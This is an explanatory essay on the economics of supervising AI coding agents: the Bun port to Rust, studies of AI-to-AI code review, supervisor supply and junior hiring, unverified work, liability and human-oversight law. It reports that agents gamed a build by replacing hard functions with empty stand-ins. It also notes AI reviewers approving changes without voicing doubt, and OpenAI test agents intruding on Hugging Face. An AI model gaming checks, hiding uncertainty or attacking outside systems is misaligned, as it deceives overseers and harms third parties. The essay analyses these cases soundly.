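Claude Code depends on Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent a recurring kind of memory fault. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how one engineer oversaw up to 64 Claude agents at a time as they translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The change added just over a million lines. To read them all in those 11 days, a person would have had to read more than 3,800 lines an hour around the clock.

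Bun's existing tests made that unnecessary. They are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the old program and the new one. On one platform, there are about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. No one had deleted or skipped any. The programmer Willison (2026) considers the test suite crucial to the port because it could define correct behaviour.

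Sumner focused mostly on the process. Sumner and Claude discussed how to translate common patterns for about three hours, then tested the process on three files before the full run of 1,448. After that, Sumner watched the agents' output and, when something went wrong, corrected the instructions for all the agents instead of repairing the code by hand. This happened first when agents working side by side undid one another's changes, and later when agents told to get the code to compile replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins.

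Two more agents reviewed each piece of translated code, and Sumner checked that they were catching real discrepancies. The tests replaced line-by-line reading of the whole program, though Sumner still read a good deal of the old and new code side by side. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that porting the code by hand would have taken three engineers a year.

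The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One other came from a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but evidently no test did, and the agents reviewing the code also missed the problem. The new version has shipped as Bun 1.4.

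This method suits translation best, because a working program already defines the right answer. For a new feature, someone first has to decide what it should do and write tests for it, so some of the attention saved in review goes into that work. The port's supervisor was also unusually well qualified. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone, and someone who knew the code less well might not have noticed when the agents were cheating on the compiler. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used a model that wasn't yet available to the public.

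### When AI reviews AI

If two reviewers each miss 45% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss about 20%. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that a model reviewing code written by a model from its own family is close to the second case, because both were trained on much of the same material.

Reviews by different models find many of the same problems, but overlap less than repeated reviews by the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by a Claude model, then had that model and others review them. When the same model reviewed the work twice, 52% of what the two reviews found was common to both. For reviews by different models, the overlap was 37–46%. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while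 one review by that model and one by an OpenAI model found 56.7%.

Variety may not fully explain the difference, because two reviews by the OpenAI model did about as well as the mixed pair. That model may have been the better reviewer. Song also had to discard one batch of records of doubtful origin, and the models are no longer the newest. Even the best pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

The agents that reviewed Bun's code saw the finished change without the reasoning behind it. Sumner thinks this matters because an agent that has just written code is biased towards getting it accepted. In Song's experiment, reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the session where the model wrote the work. The gap is too small to be reliable. Sumner's reviewers were also told to assume that the code was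 wrong, which may have helped more than hiding the reasoning.

Models can often find mistakes in their own code when they review it. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that 89 pieces of AI-written code had security flaws, then asked each model to review the code it had written. The models recognised the flaws in 70 of the 89, but a firm that relied on self-review alone would have released the other 19.

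Reviewers do worse on faults that have already slipped past tests. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. The strongest model accepted 45% of the wrong changes at the highest effort setting tested and 67% at the lowest. The two smaller models did no better. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what a stronger test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable.

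By Shen and colleagues' count, the stronger tests reject about one in six Django changes that pass the ordinary ones, so 167 of 1,000 passing changes would be wrong. If such a reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones, the average rates across all the settings tested, it would reject about 164 changes. The supervisor could read those and leave the other 836 unread. About 75 of the unread changes would be wrong, or 9% instead of 17%. At roughly nine cents a review for the strongest model, this is a very cheap way to halve the error rate, but 9% is still too high to let important changes go unread.

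The accuracy of AI reviewers depends heavily on the code they review. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers judged small programs whose labels as correct or faulty had been carefully audited. They accepted only 1.0% of the faulty programs but rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain each verdict and propose a fix, they rejected 16.0% of the correct programs. Asking for reviews that look more thorough can therefore create more work for the person who has to sort out the rejections.

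*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers, but accepts that a model may miss the kinds of faults it tends to produce. It also notes that unsure human reviewers usually say so, while an unsure model may approve a change without mentioning its doubt. It proposes training reviewing models to abstain when they are uncertain, so that people see only those cases. That would help with changes the model doubts, but not with faults in changes it confidently approves.

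How often this matters in everyday development is unknown. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collected a large set of cases in which one AI product reviewed another's work, but public records seldom show which model each product used or which changes were faulty. The paper proposes planting known faults in realistic changes and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author with reviewers that don't.

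## The supply of people able to supervise agents

Permission settings, tests and AI reviewers reduce the supervision a task needs. A firm could instead hire more supervisors, since doubling the supervision hours in the capacity formula doubles the number of tasks. Anthropic's staff tripled in a year, yet Wilmers and colleagues still call human attention the bottleneck there. New hires help only if they know the work well enough to judge it. Agents may also be taking over the junior jobs in which people used to gain that knowledge, so the supply of supervisors could shrink just as firms need more.

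### Experts and the questions they answer

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) builds on a model of organisations that the economist Luis Garicano introduced in 2000. In that model, workers attempt problems, solve the common ones and pass the rest up to an expert, who can then avoid routine work. The paper quotes Alfred Sloan of General Motors, who wrote in 1924 that he worked fairly hard, "but on exceptions".

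Suppose a worker needs one unit of time for each problem and solves a share z of them. Each question that goes up takes a fraction h of a unit of the expert's time. One worker then uses h(1 − z) of the expert's time, so the number of workers an expert can serve is

span = 1 / (h(1 − z))

If h is 0.1 and z is 0.8, each worker uses 2% of the expert's time and the expert can serve 50. The same calculation works for agents, but it ignores queues, so 50 is an upper limit.

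An expert can supervise more agents if the agents solve more problems themselves. An expert who can supervise 50 agents that solve 80% of their problems could supervise 100 that solve 90%. But the problems that the better agents still refer to the expert are likely to be harder, and if each takes twice as long to answer, the expert can again supervise only 50.

With h at 0.1, the expert can still answer only ten questions per unit of time, so a larger span doesn't mean more work gets done. Suppose the expert could solve 95% of all problems, including everything the agents can solve. When the agents fail on 20% of problems, the expert can solve three-quarters of the problems passed on, or 7.5 out of ten. When the agents fail on only 10%, the expert can solve half, or five out of ten. To stay as useful as before, the expert would have to know more, and people who know that much are harder to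 find.

Garicano's workers know when they are stuck. Agents often don't, so someone has to check at least some of the work they believe they have finished. If such a check takes a fraction k of a unit, the span becomes

span = 1 / (h(1 − z) + k·z)

The last column of the table assumes that k is 0.02, a fifth of the time the expert needs for an ordinary question.

| Problems agents solve | Time per question | Span, questions only | Span, with checks |
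|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 50 | 28 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 100 | 36 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 50 | 26 |

In the last row, the agents have improved, but the expert can supervise slightly fewer of them than at the start. An expert who still checked everything could supervise only 50 agents, even if the agents solved every problem.

### Who becomes a supervisor

Ide and Talamàs add AI to this model and work out which people end up in which jobs. In their version, firms convert computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. The results depend on how much the agents know and whether they can work autonomously or only give advice.

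| Kind of AI | Who changes jobs | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, as capable as ordinary workers | Top experts turn to supporting agents, and some workers become specialists | The most knowledgeable gain and the least knowledgeable lose |
| Autonomous, as capable as experts | Some experts return to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable gain |
| Advice only | Nobody competes with AI for routine work | The least knowledgeable gain most, but total output is lower |

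The first kind hurts the least knowledgeable people in two ways. Agents compete with them for routine work, and the best experts leave to support agents, so the people still doing routine work have to ask for help from someone less knowledgeable than those experts.

In this model, the supply of supervisors depends on how capable the agents are. When agents are as capable as ordinary workers, people who used to do routine work move up to handling exceptions, although they know less than the specialists before them. When agents are as capable as experts, fewer people work as specialists. Anyone who predicts that supervisors will stay scarce therefore has to specify how capable the agents will be.

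The model can't test whether attention is the binding constraint, because Ide and Talamàs assume it is by treating computing power as abundant compared with human time. They also take each person's knowledge as given, so the model doesn't show how a worker learns enough to become an expert.

### How much a supervisor needs to know

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions gives some idea of how much knowledge it takes to direct an agent. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which accounting rules a program had to enforce.

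A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject, and whether the user had a software-related job.

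Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate. If that is right, firms can choose supervisors from a fairly large group, since working knowledge of the subject is much more common than mastery. The group may also extend well beyond programmers. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though they may have been more likely to tell Claude that it had succeeded.

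Claude judged both expertise and success from the same record, so a smooth session could make its user look more expert. The raw gap between novices' five actions per instruction and experts' 12 exaggerates how much more experts delegate. With the kind of task, the model and other factors held constant, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions per instruction, or about 41% over the four steps.

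A session could also count as a success even if its code contained a fault that nobody noticed. Expertise may matter more for checking agents' work than for directing it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed more of the hidden faults than intermediate ones, although the groups were small. A firm could plausibly find many people who can direct agents but far fewer who can tell whether the results are sound.

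### Whether supervisors keep their skills

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They kept checking the rest, and some worried about losing the skills that checking requires. The company calls this the "paradox of supervision". It resembles Bainbridge's argument about operators who fall out of practice, except that here people also need their skills to catch errors in ordinary work.

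One security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way". It was the kind of solution a talented junior engineer might suggest, and only an experienced person would have recognised the problem. Another engineer said that debugging by hand used to involve reading a lot of code and documentation that didn't help with the problem but taught them how the system worked. Engineers don't learn this when Claude goes straight to the fault.

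Their colleagues disagreed about how much this mattered. One admitted to losing programming skills but expected to be able to recover them if necessary. Others thought they learned faster because they could test more ideas. Some deliberately solved problems without Claude to stay in practice.

Interviewees also described a change in how junior staff learn. One employee said they asked more questions than before but put 80–90% of them to Claude. A senior engineer regretted that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Junior staff may still miss what a senior colleague would have told them without being asked.

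The survey recorded worries but didn't test anyone's skills. The answers weren't anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. The survey dates from August 2025, when the company's best models were much weaker, so the share of work that people can fully delegate has probably risen.

### The missing junior loop

Experienced people can at least lose skills slowly. Someone who never gets a first job may not acquire them at all. Catalini and colleagues, whose wider model treats verification as the limit on growth, call this the missing junior loop. They describe society's stock of human experience, S, with an equation that in simpler notation is

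change in S per year = δ · E^γ · (M + σP)^(1 − γ) − d·S

E is time spent in education, M is time spent doing routine work, and P is time spent practising in simulations. The fidelity σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much people learn from an hour of simulation compared with an hour of real work. The exponent γ measures how much of a skill is theory, δ is the rate of learning, and d is the share of experience lost each year as people forget or retire.

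Because the equation multiplies education and practice, neither can fully replace the other. Routine work beside an expert also shows juniors which details the expert ignores. Catalini and colleagues argue that people need this knowledge to judge an agent's work. A firm that gives routine work to agents because they are cheaper reduces M and therefore the number of people who could later supervise agents.

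When γ is 0.3, the stock of experience eventually falls to about 32% of its old level if agents take over 80% of routine work and nobody practises in simulations. If people instead spend the freed time in simulations that teach half as much per hour as the work did, it falls to about 70%.

The decline is slow. If 5% of experience disappears each year, the stock without simulations is only 15% smaller after five years and 27% smaller after ten. These figures are invented, but at any plausible rate of loss, it is too early to tell from 2026 data whether the loop will produce a shortage. Firms also have little reason to prepare for one, since competitors may hire away the juniors they train.

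The equation leaves out what people learn by supervising agents. A junior who reviews twenty pieces of work a day and later finds out which ones failed might learn faster than one who writes a single piece by hand. Ide and Talamàs cite conflicting examples. Junior analysts in investment banks became more distant from senior partners as AI took over their tasks. But merger lawyers reported in a 2022 survey that automated document review had let juniors move on to client work and legal analysis.

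### Junior hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic's own figures fit the first step of the loop. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study by Wilmers and colleagues, in which the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Junior job advertisements dropped most sharply after December 2025, and by April 2026 engineering and research teams were giving lower-level hiring less priority. 华尔街见闻 reports a similar pattern in administrative departments, which stayed small while the rest of the company grew.

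The number of junior technical staff can grow even as their share falls. Technical staff made up 61% of Anthropic's workforce at the start and 56% at the end. If the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 employees over that time, its junior technical staff would have grown from about 128 to 235, an increase of more than 80%. This estimate is rough because the periods don't match exactly, but Anthropic was probably hiring more juniors in 2026 than in early 2025. The number of juniors it hired would have fallen only if its technical hiring grew less than threefold.

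The 9% is also less unusual than it looks. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that new graduates made up 7% of hires at large technology companies and under 6% at start-ups. Not all junior employees are new graduates, so the categories differ, but Anthropic may have moved from an unusually high share to an ordinary one. A company that triples in size also has a reason to prefer people who need little training.

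Even so, in the company's April 2026 survey, which Token Runner also quotes, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five in software said AI had reduced their hiring. If Anthropic were only short of human hours, managers should have wanted more people of every kind. Their answers suggest either that they lack people with good judgment, or that agents have taken over more work than supervising them has added.

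Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise in a particular field. This is compatible with the Claude Code study if a working knowledge of a subject is enough to direct an agent and greater technical depth adds little. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a similar reason in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. He says that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and that the "returns on intuition" have risen now that Claude can run them.

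Hochstein objects that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. Hochstein also doubts that the company tests judgment separately, and suspects that interviewers still try to infer it from coding and design questions. If so, firms may be short of supervisors partly because they fail to recognize people who could do the job, possibly including some of the juniors they turn away. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that delegation to OpenAI's agents appears to depend more on expertise than on age.

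Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study, published when the company could have been weeks from a stock market listing. But Anthropic also admits in the study that of its measures to protect its staff, which include stock ownership and moves to new roles, "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

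### Evidence from other employers

One company can't cause a general shortage of experts, because people can learn elsewhere. The evidence from other employers is mixed. SignalFire found that large technology companies were hiring less than half as many new graduates as in 2019. Much of that drop happened before coding agents were widely used, so other causes must have contributed.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford (August 2026) found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, without a discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with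 little exposure to AI. The Canadian result makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to AI, since a weak market for young workers would produce a similar pattern.

Unemployment figures show even less. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reports in Fortune (2026) that unemployment among workers in the most exposed American jobs has not risen relative to other workers. Windfall Trust argues that hiring and labour force participation may be better measures, because people who can't find a first job may never enter the workforce or take a job below their level.

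Even a proven fall in junior hiring would not be enough to show that supervisors will later be scarce. The young people affected would also have to miss out on equivalent experience at other firms or in work of their own, there would have to be no substitute for that experience, and firms would have to need as many human experts in ten years as they do now. The last condition is perhaps the most doubtful, because in Ide and Talamàs's model some specialists return to routine work if agents become as capable as today's experts.

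### Pay and new kinds of training

In theory, competition for scarce supervisory attention raises the pay of people who can supply it only in some cases. In the model of *The Turing Valley* (2024), a person who handles the problems an AI couldn't solve earns a wage equal to their chance of solving them. For the expert in the earlier example, that chance falls from 75% to 50% as the agents' success rate rises from 80% to 90%, so the wage falls by a third even though the agents still need help. People whose strengths differ from the AI's earn more because they can solve more of the problems it can't.

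Nobody seems to have compared the pay of people who supervise agents with the pay of similar people who don't. Clark's remark about intuition concerns whom Anthropic hires, not what it pays them. In the first section's example, an hour of supervision was worth $180 to $400. If real firms valued it that highly and paid much less, they should compete for supervisors and drive wages up. If pay stayed flat, that would suggest that the hour is worth less than in the example, or that enough people can already do the job. A rise would be harder to interpret, because good engineers' pay could rise for other reasons.

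There is also little evidence on training. Catalini and colleagues expect people to go from being paid while they learn to paying for practice in simulations, which AI could tailor to each learner. They hope this practice can replace apprenticeship, but that depends on σ, which nobody has measured for any existing simulation. Anthropic is helping CodePath adapt its computer science courses to AI but has not reported results.

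The most encouraging evidence is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants fixed far more hidden faults after seeing how their first solutions had done. Feedback may therefore be a quick way to teach checking, although ordinary practice could explain some of the gain. Firms that plant errors to keep reviewers alert could use the same errors to train juniors. To test whether such training can replace apprenticeship, researchers would have to assign some trainees to ordinary junior work and others to simulated practice, then, several years later, compare how many faults each group finds in agents' work on unfamiliar systems.

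## Why firms may deploy work that nobody has verified

A firm that is short of supervisors can train more of them or let agents' work go out unchecked. Under the checking rule, a firm should skip a review whenever it costs more than the loss it would prevent, no matter who bears that loss. But a firm may count only the losses it expects to pay for itself, and then it will also skip reviews that the rule would require. Catalini and colleagues argue that as agents become cheaper, firms will deploy more and more unverified work.

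### Two costs and two cut-offs

Their model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. In its simplest form, the cost of having an agent do task i is

c_A(i) = i / K

K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. A firm prefers an agent when c_A, the cost of using the agent for a task, is below w, the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. As K grows, c_A falls for every task, until agents are cheaper for all of them.

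The cost to verify a task is

c_H(i) = w · t_fb(i) / S

Here t_fb is the feedback time, how long the truth about a result takes to become known, and S is the checker's experience. A firm verifies the task only if c_H is below B, the most it will pay for verification.

A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Suppose w is $60 an hour and S is 4. Verification costs $30 if the outcome is known after two hours, but $30,000 if it takes a year of 2,000 working hours.

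The second figure looks far too high, because nobody spends a year reading one result. Catalini and colleagues reply that whoever signs off on the work is answerable for it until the truth is known, and must be paid for that risk as well as for the reading. That is reasonable for an investment or a bridge, but the formula then combines payment for attention with payment for risk, and the two need different remedies. The $30,000 might include pay for only half an hour of attention, and hiring more supervisors would not reduce the rest.

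More experience can also make verification more expensive. If someone with four times the experience checks work in a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Firms may then stop verifying the tasks that most need an expert.

### Four zones of work

The two cut-offs divide all tasks into four zones. The shares in this table are invented.

| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Share of tasks now | Share after computing gets cheaper |
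|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 30% | 45% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 25% | 35% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 25% | 10% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 20% | 10% |

The model's "verifiable share" is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone, where agents are cheap and people can afford to check their work. Its "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Both shares start at 55%, so the gap is zero, even though a quarter of all tasks are in the runaway risk zone. After computing gets cheaper, the first share is 80% and the second is still 55%, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

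The gap is therefore a poor measure of danger while many tasks are still too expensive to automate. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the danger comes from the size of the runaway risk zone, which grows from 25% to 35% in the example. The two measures agree only once agents can do everything cheaply.

In the model, verification also becomes harder over time. Fewer people gain experience through junior work, which lowers S and raises c_H. Experts who correct agents produce training data that helps the next agents do the same work, so c_A falls further. The paper calls this second effect the "codifier's curse".

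Suppose a task in the runaway risk zone costs $90 for a person to do or $5 for an agent, and verifying the agent's work costs another $120. A verified agent costs $125, more than a person, so the firm's choice is between a person and an unchecked agent. The unchecked agent saves $85, so using it is profitable as long as the firm expects to pay less than that for the agent's errors, however much those errors cost everyone else.

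For the economy as a whole, the model gives the harm from unverified work as

X = (1 − τ) · (1 − s) · L

L is the amount of agent work, s is the share of it that people can afford to verify, and τ is how closely agents follow what people intended. If L is 1,000 agent-hours, s is 55% and τ is 90%, then 450 hours of work go unverified. X, the work that uses resources without doing what anyone wanted, is 10% of that, or 45 hours' worth. The formula assumes that verified work does no harm, although reviewers miss some faults.

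The paper's examples of hidden risk include the property company Zillow, whose pricing model overvalued houses until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that Catalini also cites the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Both cases show that automated decisions can look sound until they fail. But Zillow itself owned the overpriced houses, so its case is better evidence that firms misjudge risks than that they knowingly pass them on.

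### What the model leaves open

The paper is theoretical. It shows that the gap widens if computing power keeps growing and people's ability to verify doesn't keep up, but it doesn't estimate how many tasks are in each zone or how fast the boundaries are moving. In the basic version of the theory, the amount of agent work grows with computing power, and agents run wherever they are cheap. Because no firm in this version ever holds an agent back, it can't be used to estimate how often real firms would.

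The central claim, that human verification limits growth, is also stronger than the equations. The model combines two kinds of labor:

effective labor = (human steering and verification)^(1 − a) × (measurable work)^a

Measurable work includes whatever agent work people can verify. If a is 0.7, a tenfold increase in measurable work raises effective labor about fivefold without any more human time. Human verification is therefore valuable in the model but isn't strictly a binding constraint, because adding agent work still raises output. Damage eventually stops growth. If s and τ stay the same, harm rises in proportion to the amount of agent work while output rises more slowly, so at some point adding agents does more harm than good.

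Another problem is that human verification stays scarce partly by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a test that a program must pass, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than verification. By that definition, the tests that replaced line-by-line reading in the Bun port were execution. Each time someone automates a check, it stops counting as verification, so the category includes only the checks that still need a person.

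It makes sense to distinguish human verification from automated checks, because automated checks get cheaper as computing does and so can't remain the scarce input. Agents also tend to optimise whatever people measure, and measures fail most often in unusual cases, such as the file-name limit that Bun's tests missed.

A firm can use the distinction to decide where to put its people, but not to tell how much they limit output, which depends on how much checking is left for them. If tests and proofs handled 95% of the checking, the remaining 5% would still be the bottleneck, but the same supervisors could cover twenty times as much work.

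### The dispute over human judgment

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) gives firms a reason to keep people involved even as AI improves. It distinguishes opportunity judgment, which is seeing that something could be better, from payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do in a given situation. A fully automated system needs both specified in advance, so it adapts less well than a person would. The paper calls this loss the flexibility gap.

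In their model, a worker improves a piece of work repeatedly and stops on failing to see another improvement. If the chance of seeing one is γ each time and each improvement is worth M, the whole process is worth

V = M · γ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.8, V is 4M. An automated system with 90% of that judgment has a γ of 0.72, and V falls to about 2.6M. A 10% loss of judgment lowers V by 36%, because missing one improvement also means missing all the later ones. The automated system would have to gain about 56% more from each improvement to bring V back to 4M.

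Better tools can therefore make full automation less attractive. If a person with the old tools gains $100 from each improvement, the automated system has to gain $156 to be as attractive. If better tools raise the person's gain to $150, the system has to gain $233. But this assumes the automated system's own performance stays the same. A better AI model would usually raise both gains, and if it raised each by half, the comparison would be unchanged.

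Catalini and colleagues object that the flexibility gap is shrinking, because agents learn from the experts who correct them. They add that someone who can judge one agent's work may be unable to judge the work of a hundred. In an interview in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini calls appeals to scope, taste and judgment "mostly cope" and expects machines to match human intuition in less than a decade. But the interview names frontier research, politics and deciding what is worth doing as areas where measurement is much harder.

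The point about a hundred agents is persuasive, since a supervisor with good judgment still has only so many hours. Whether the flexibility gap is shrinking is an empirical question, and if it is, agents should need less and less help with a kind of task once experts have corrected them on it. Agrawal and colleagues recognize that a firm may keep people involved simply because the work is better and earns more, which the other model mostly leaves out. That motive is weaker when somebody else bears the consequences of the mistakes.

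### When outsiders bear the loss

Suppose a review costs $100 and avoids an expected loss of $160, of which the firm would bear $60 and outsiders $100.

| | Firm | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | −$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| No review | −$60 | −$100 | −$160 |

The firm saves $40 by skipping the review, while society loses $60. The firm bears 37.5% of the loss and would review only if it bore at least 62.5%. It can choose to skip the review without being careless or mistaken about the risk.

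The same thing can happen inside a firm. An employee whose bonus depends on output may bear almost none of the firm's $60. Catalini and colleagues cite research on employees who secretly use AI to produce more, and argue that these employees leave their employer with the errors in their unverified work.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose new laws raise the firm's share of the loss to $112, so that reviewing now pays. A rival has the same costs, and if only one of them skips review, it ships sooner and takes customers worth $30 from the other. The firm's results are then:

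| | Rival reviews | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | −$100 | −$130 |
| Firm skips | −$82 | −$112 |

Each firm does better by skipping review, whether or not its rival reviews. Both therefore skip, and each ends up $12 worse off than if both had reviewed. The $30 is mostly a transfer between the two firms, though customers may gain something from getting the product earlier. Reviewing would pay again only if each firm had to bear more than $130 of the $160 loss. If shipping first were worth more than $60, even bearing the whole loss wouldn't make reviewing pay.

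Reputation can reverse this. Take the original firm, which bears $60, and suppose the review avoids a 2% chance of an $8,000 failure. If a failure became public, the firm would also lose future business. With v as the chance that it becomes public and F as the profit lost, the firm should review when

60 + 0.02 · v · F > 100

If half of all failures become public, F must exceed $4,000. If a rival also gains $30 by shipping first, F must exceed $7,000. Reputation therefore works best when failures surface quickly, people can trace them to the firm, and customers have a better alternative. It works badly if every competitor also skips review, or if the people harmed were never customers.

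Customers may also be unable to tell verified work from unverified work. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a used-car market in which buyers can't spot the bad cars, so sellers of good ones can't charge enough to stay in business. A firm could prove that it had reviewed its work by keeping records of who approved each result and how. The paper favours cryptographic records and blockchains for this. Catalini founded MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab and helped create the digital currency Diem, which is a reason to be a little wary of that recommendation. An ordinary audit log might be enough for many firms.

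Some of the benefit of checking goes to other firms. If one firm finds a fault in a model that a thousand others use, that firm pays for the search but all of them benefit. So even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would do less checking than is best for everyone.

### Liability, insurance and contracts

In a later part of the model, firms choose how much to spend on verification. They spend more when they are liable for more of the harm and when they run more agents. They spend less when agents become more reliable, which is sensible as long as firms bear the cost of the remaining errors.

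Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the firm in the example would bear the whole $160 and would review the work. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. The firm would still review if the court would consider it careless to skip a $100 review that would have prevented $160 of harm. But the court has to know what a review would have found, and when feedback times are long, the evidence may be gone by the time the court needs it.

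A firm also cannot pay more in damages than it has. A start-up with $500,000 that causes $5 million of harm can pay for at most a tenth of that harm, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make the firm careful enough. Catalini and colleagues therefore propose that firms running agents above some level of autonomy post financial guarantees or buy insurance, in proportion to the harm their agents could do.

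Insurance can easily discourage review. If a policy covers the full $160 and the premium is the same whether or not the firm reviews, skipping the review saves the firm $100. The firm has a financial reason to review only if the insurer charges at least $100 more for unreviewed work, and to do that the insurer must be able to see what the firm reviews. Catalini and colleagues therefore want standard incident reports and records of what agents did. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the widest harms from very capable systems.

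They also expect companies to sell guaranteed results instead of software, with the seller paying when an agent fails. Catalini calls this "liability as a service", according to Murray. The seller would have a strong reason to verify work, and one with many customers would know more about how agents fail than any single customer could. But they expect a few large firms to dominate the business, because only companies with enough capital could offer such guarantees.

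An ordinary contract can partly serve the same purpose. If $50 of the outsiders' $100 falls on the firm's customer, a promise to compensate the customer raises the firm's share to $110, which makes reviewing profitable. A rival with the $30 advantage would make reviewing unprofitable again. The contract also doesn't protect strangers, who had no chance to negotiate one.

### Legal duties of human oversight

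A law can also require oversight directly. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. Most coding agents would probably not count as high-risk.

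Regulators can fine a firm that breaks these rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can do so before anyone suffers harm, so enforcement doesn't depend on a victim tracing a loss to the firm.

The Act is much less specific about how much attention oversight needs. It sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of systems per person. Article 14 generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they check each result. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a firm might try to comply by having one trained person approve 300 decisions a day. A regulator could reply that nobody can oversee that many effectively, but the article doesn't define the limit.

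These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until those dates, firms have a reason to prepare for Article 14 but can't be penalised under it for skipping a review.

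Catalini tells Farsight that rules specific enough to be useful will be out of date before they take effect, and that rules general enough to last won't prevent the failures people worry about. Article 14 is general, but the paper's own proposal would also need regulators to define levels of autonomy, and those definitions would go out of date just as quickly. Catalini's priorities have also shifted. The paper calls a liability system the first practical step, while the interview's list of four priorities starts with education and retraining and includes liability only indirectly, through better data for insurers.

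### California's suit against OpenAI

A court in San Francisco may soon have to consider who should pay when a company's agents harm outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that there were about 700 agents and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

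California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, highlights the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' experiments.

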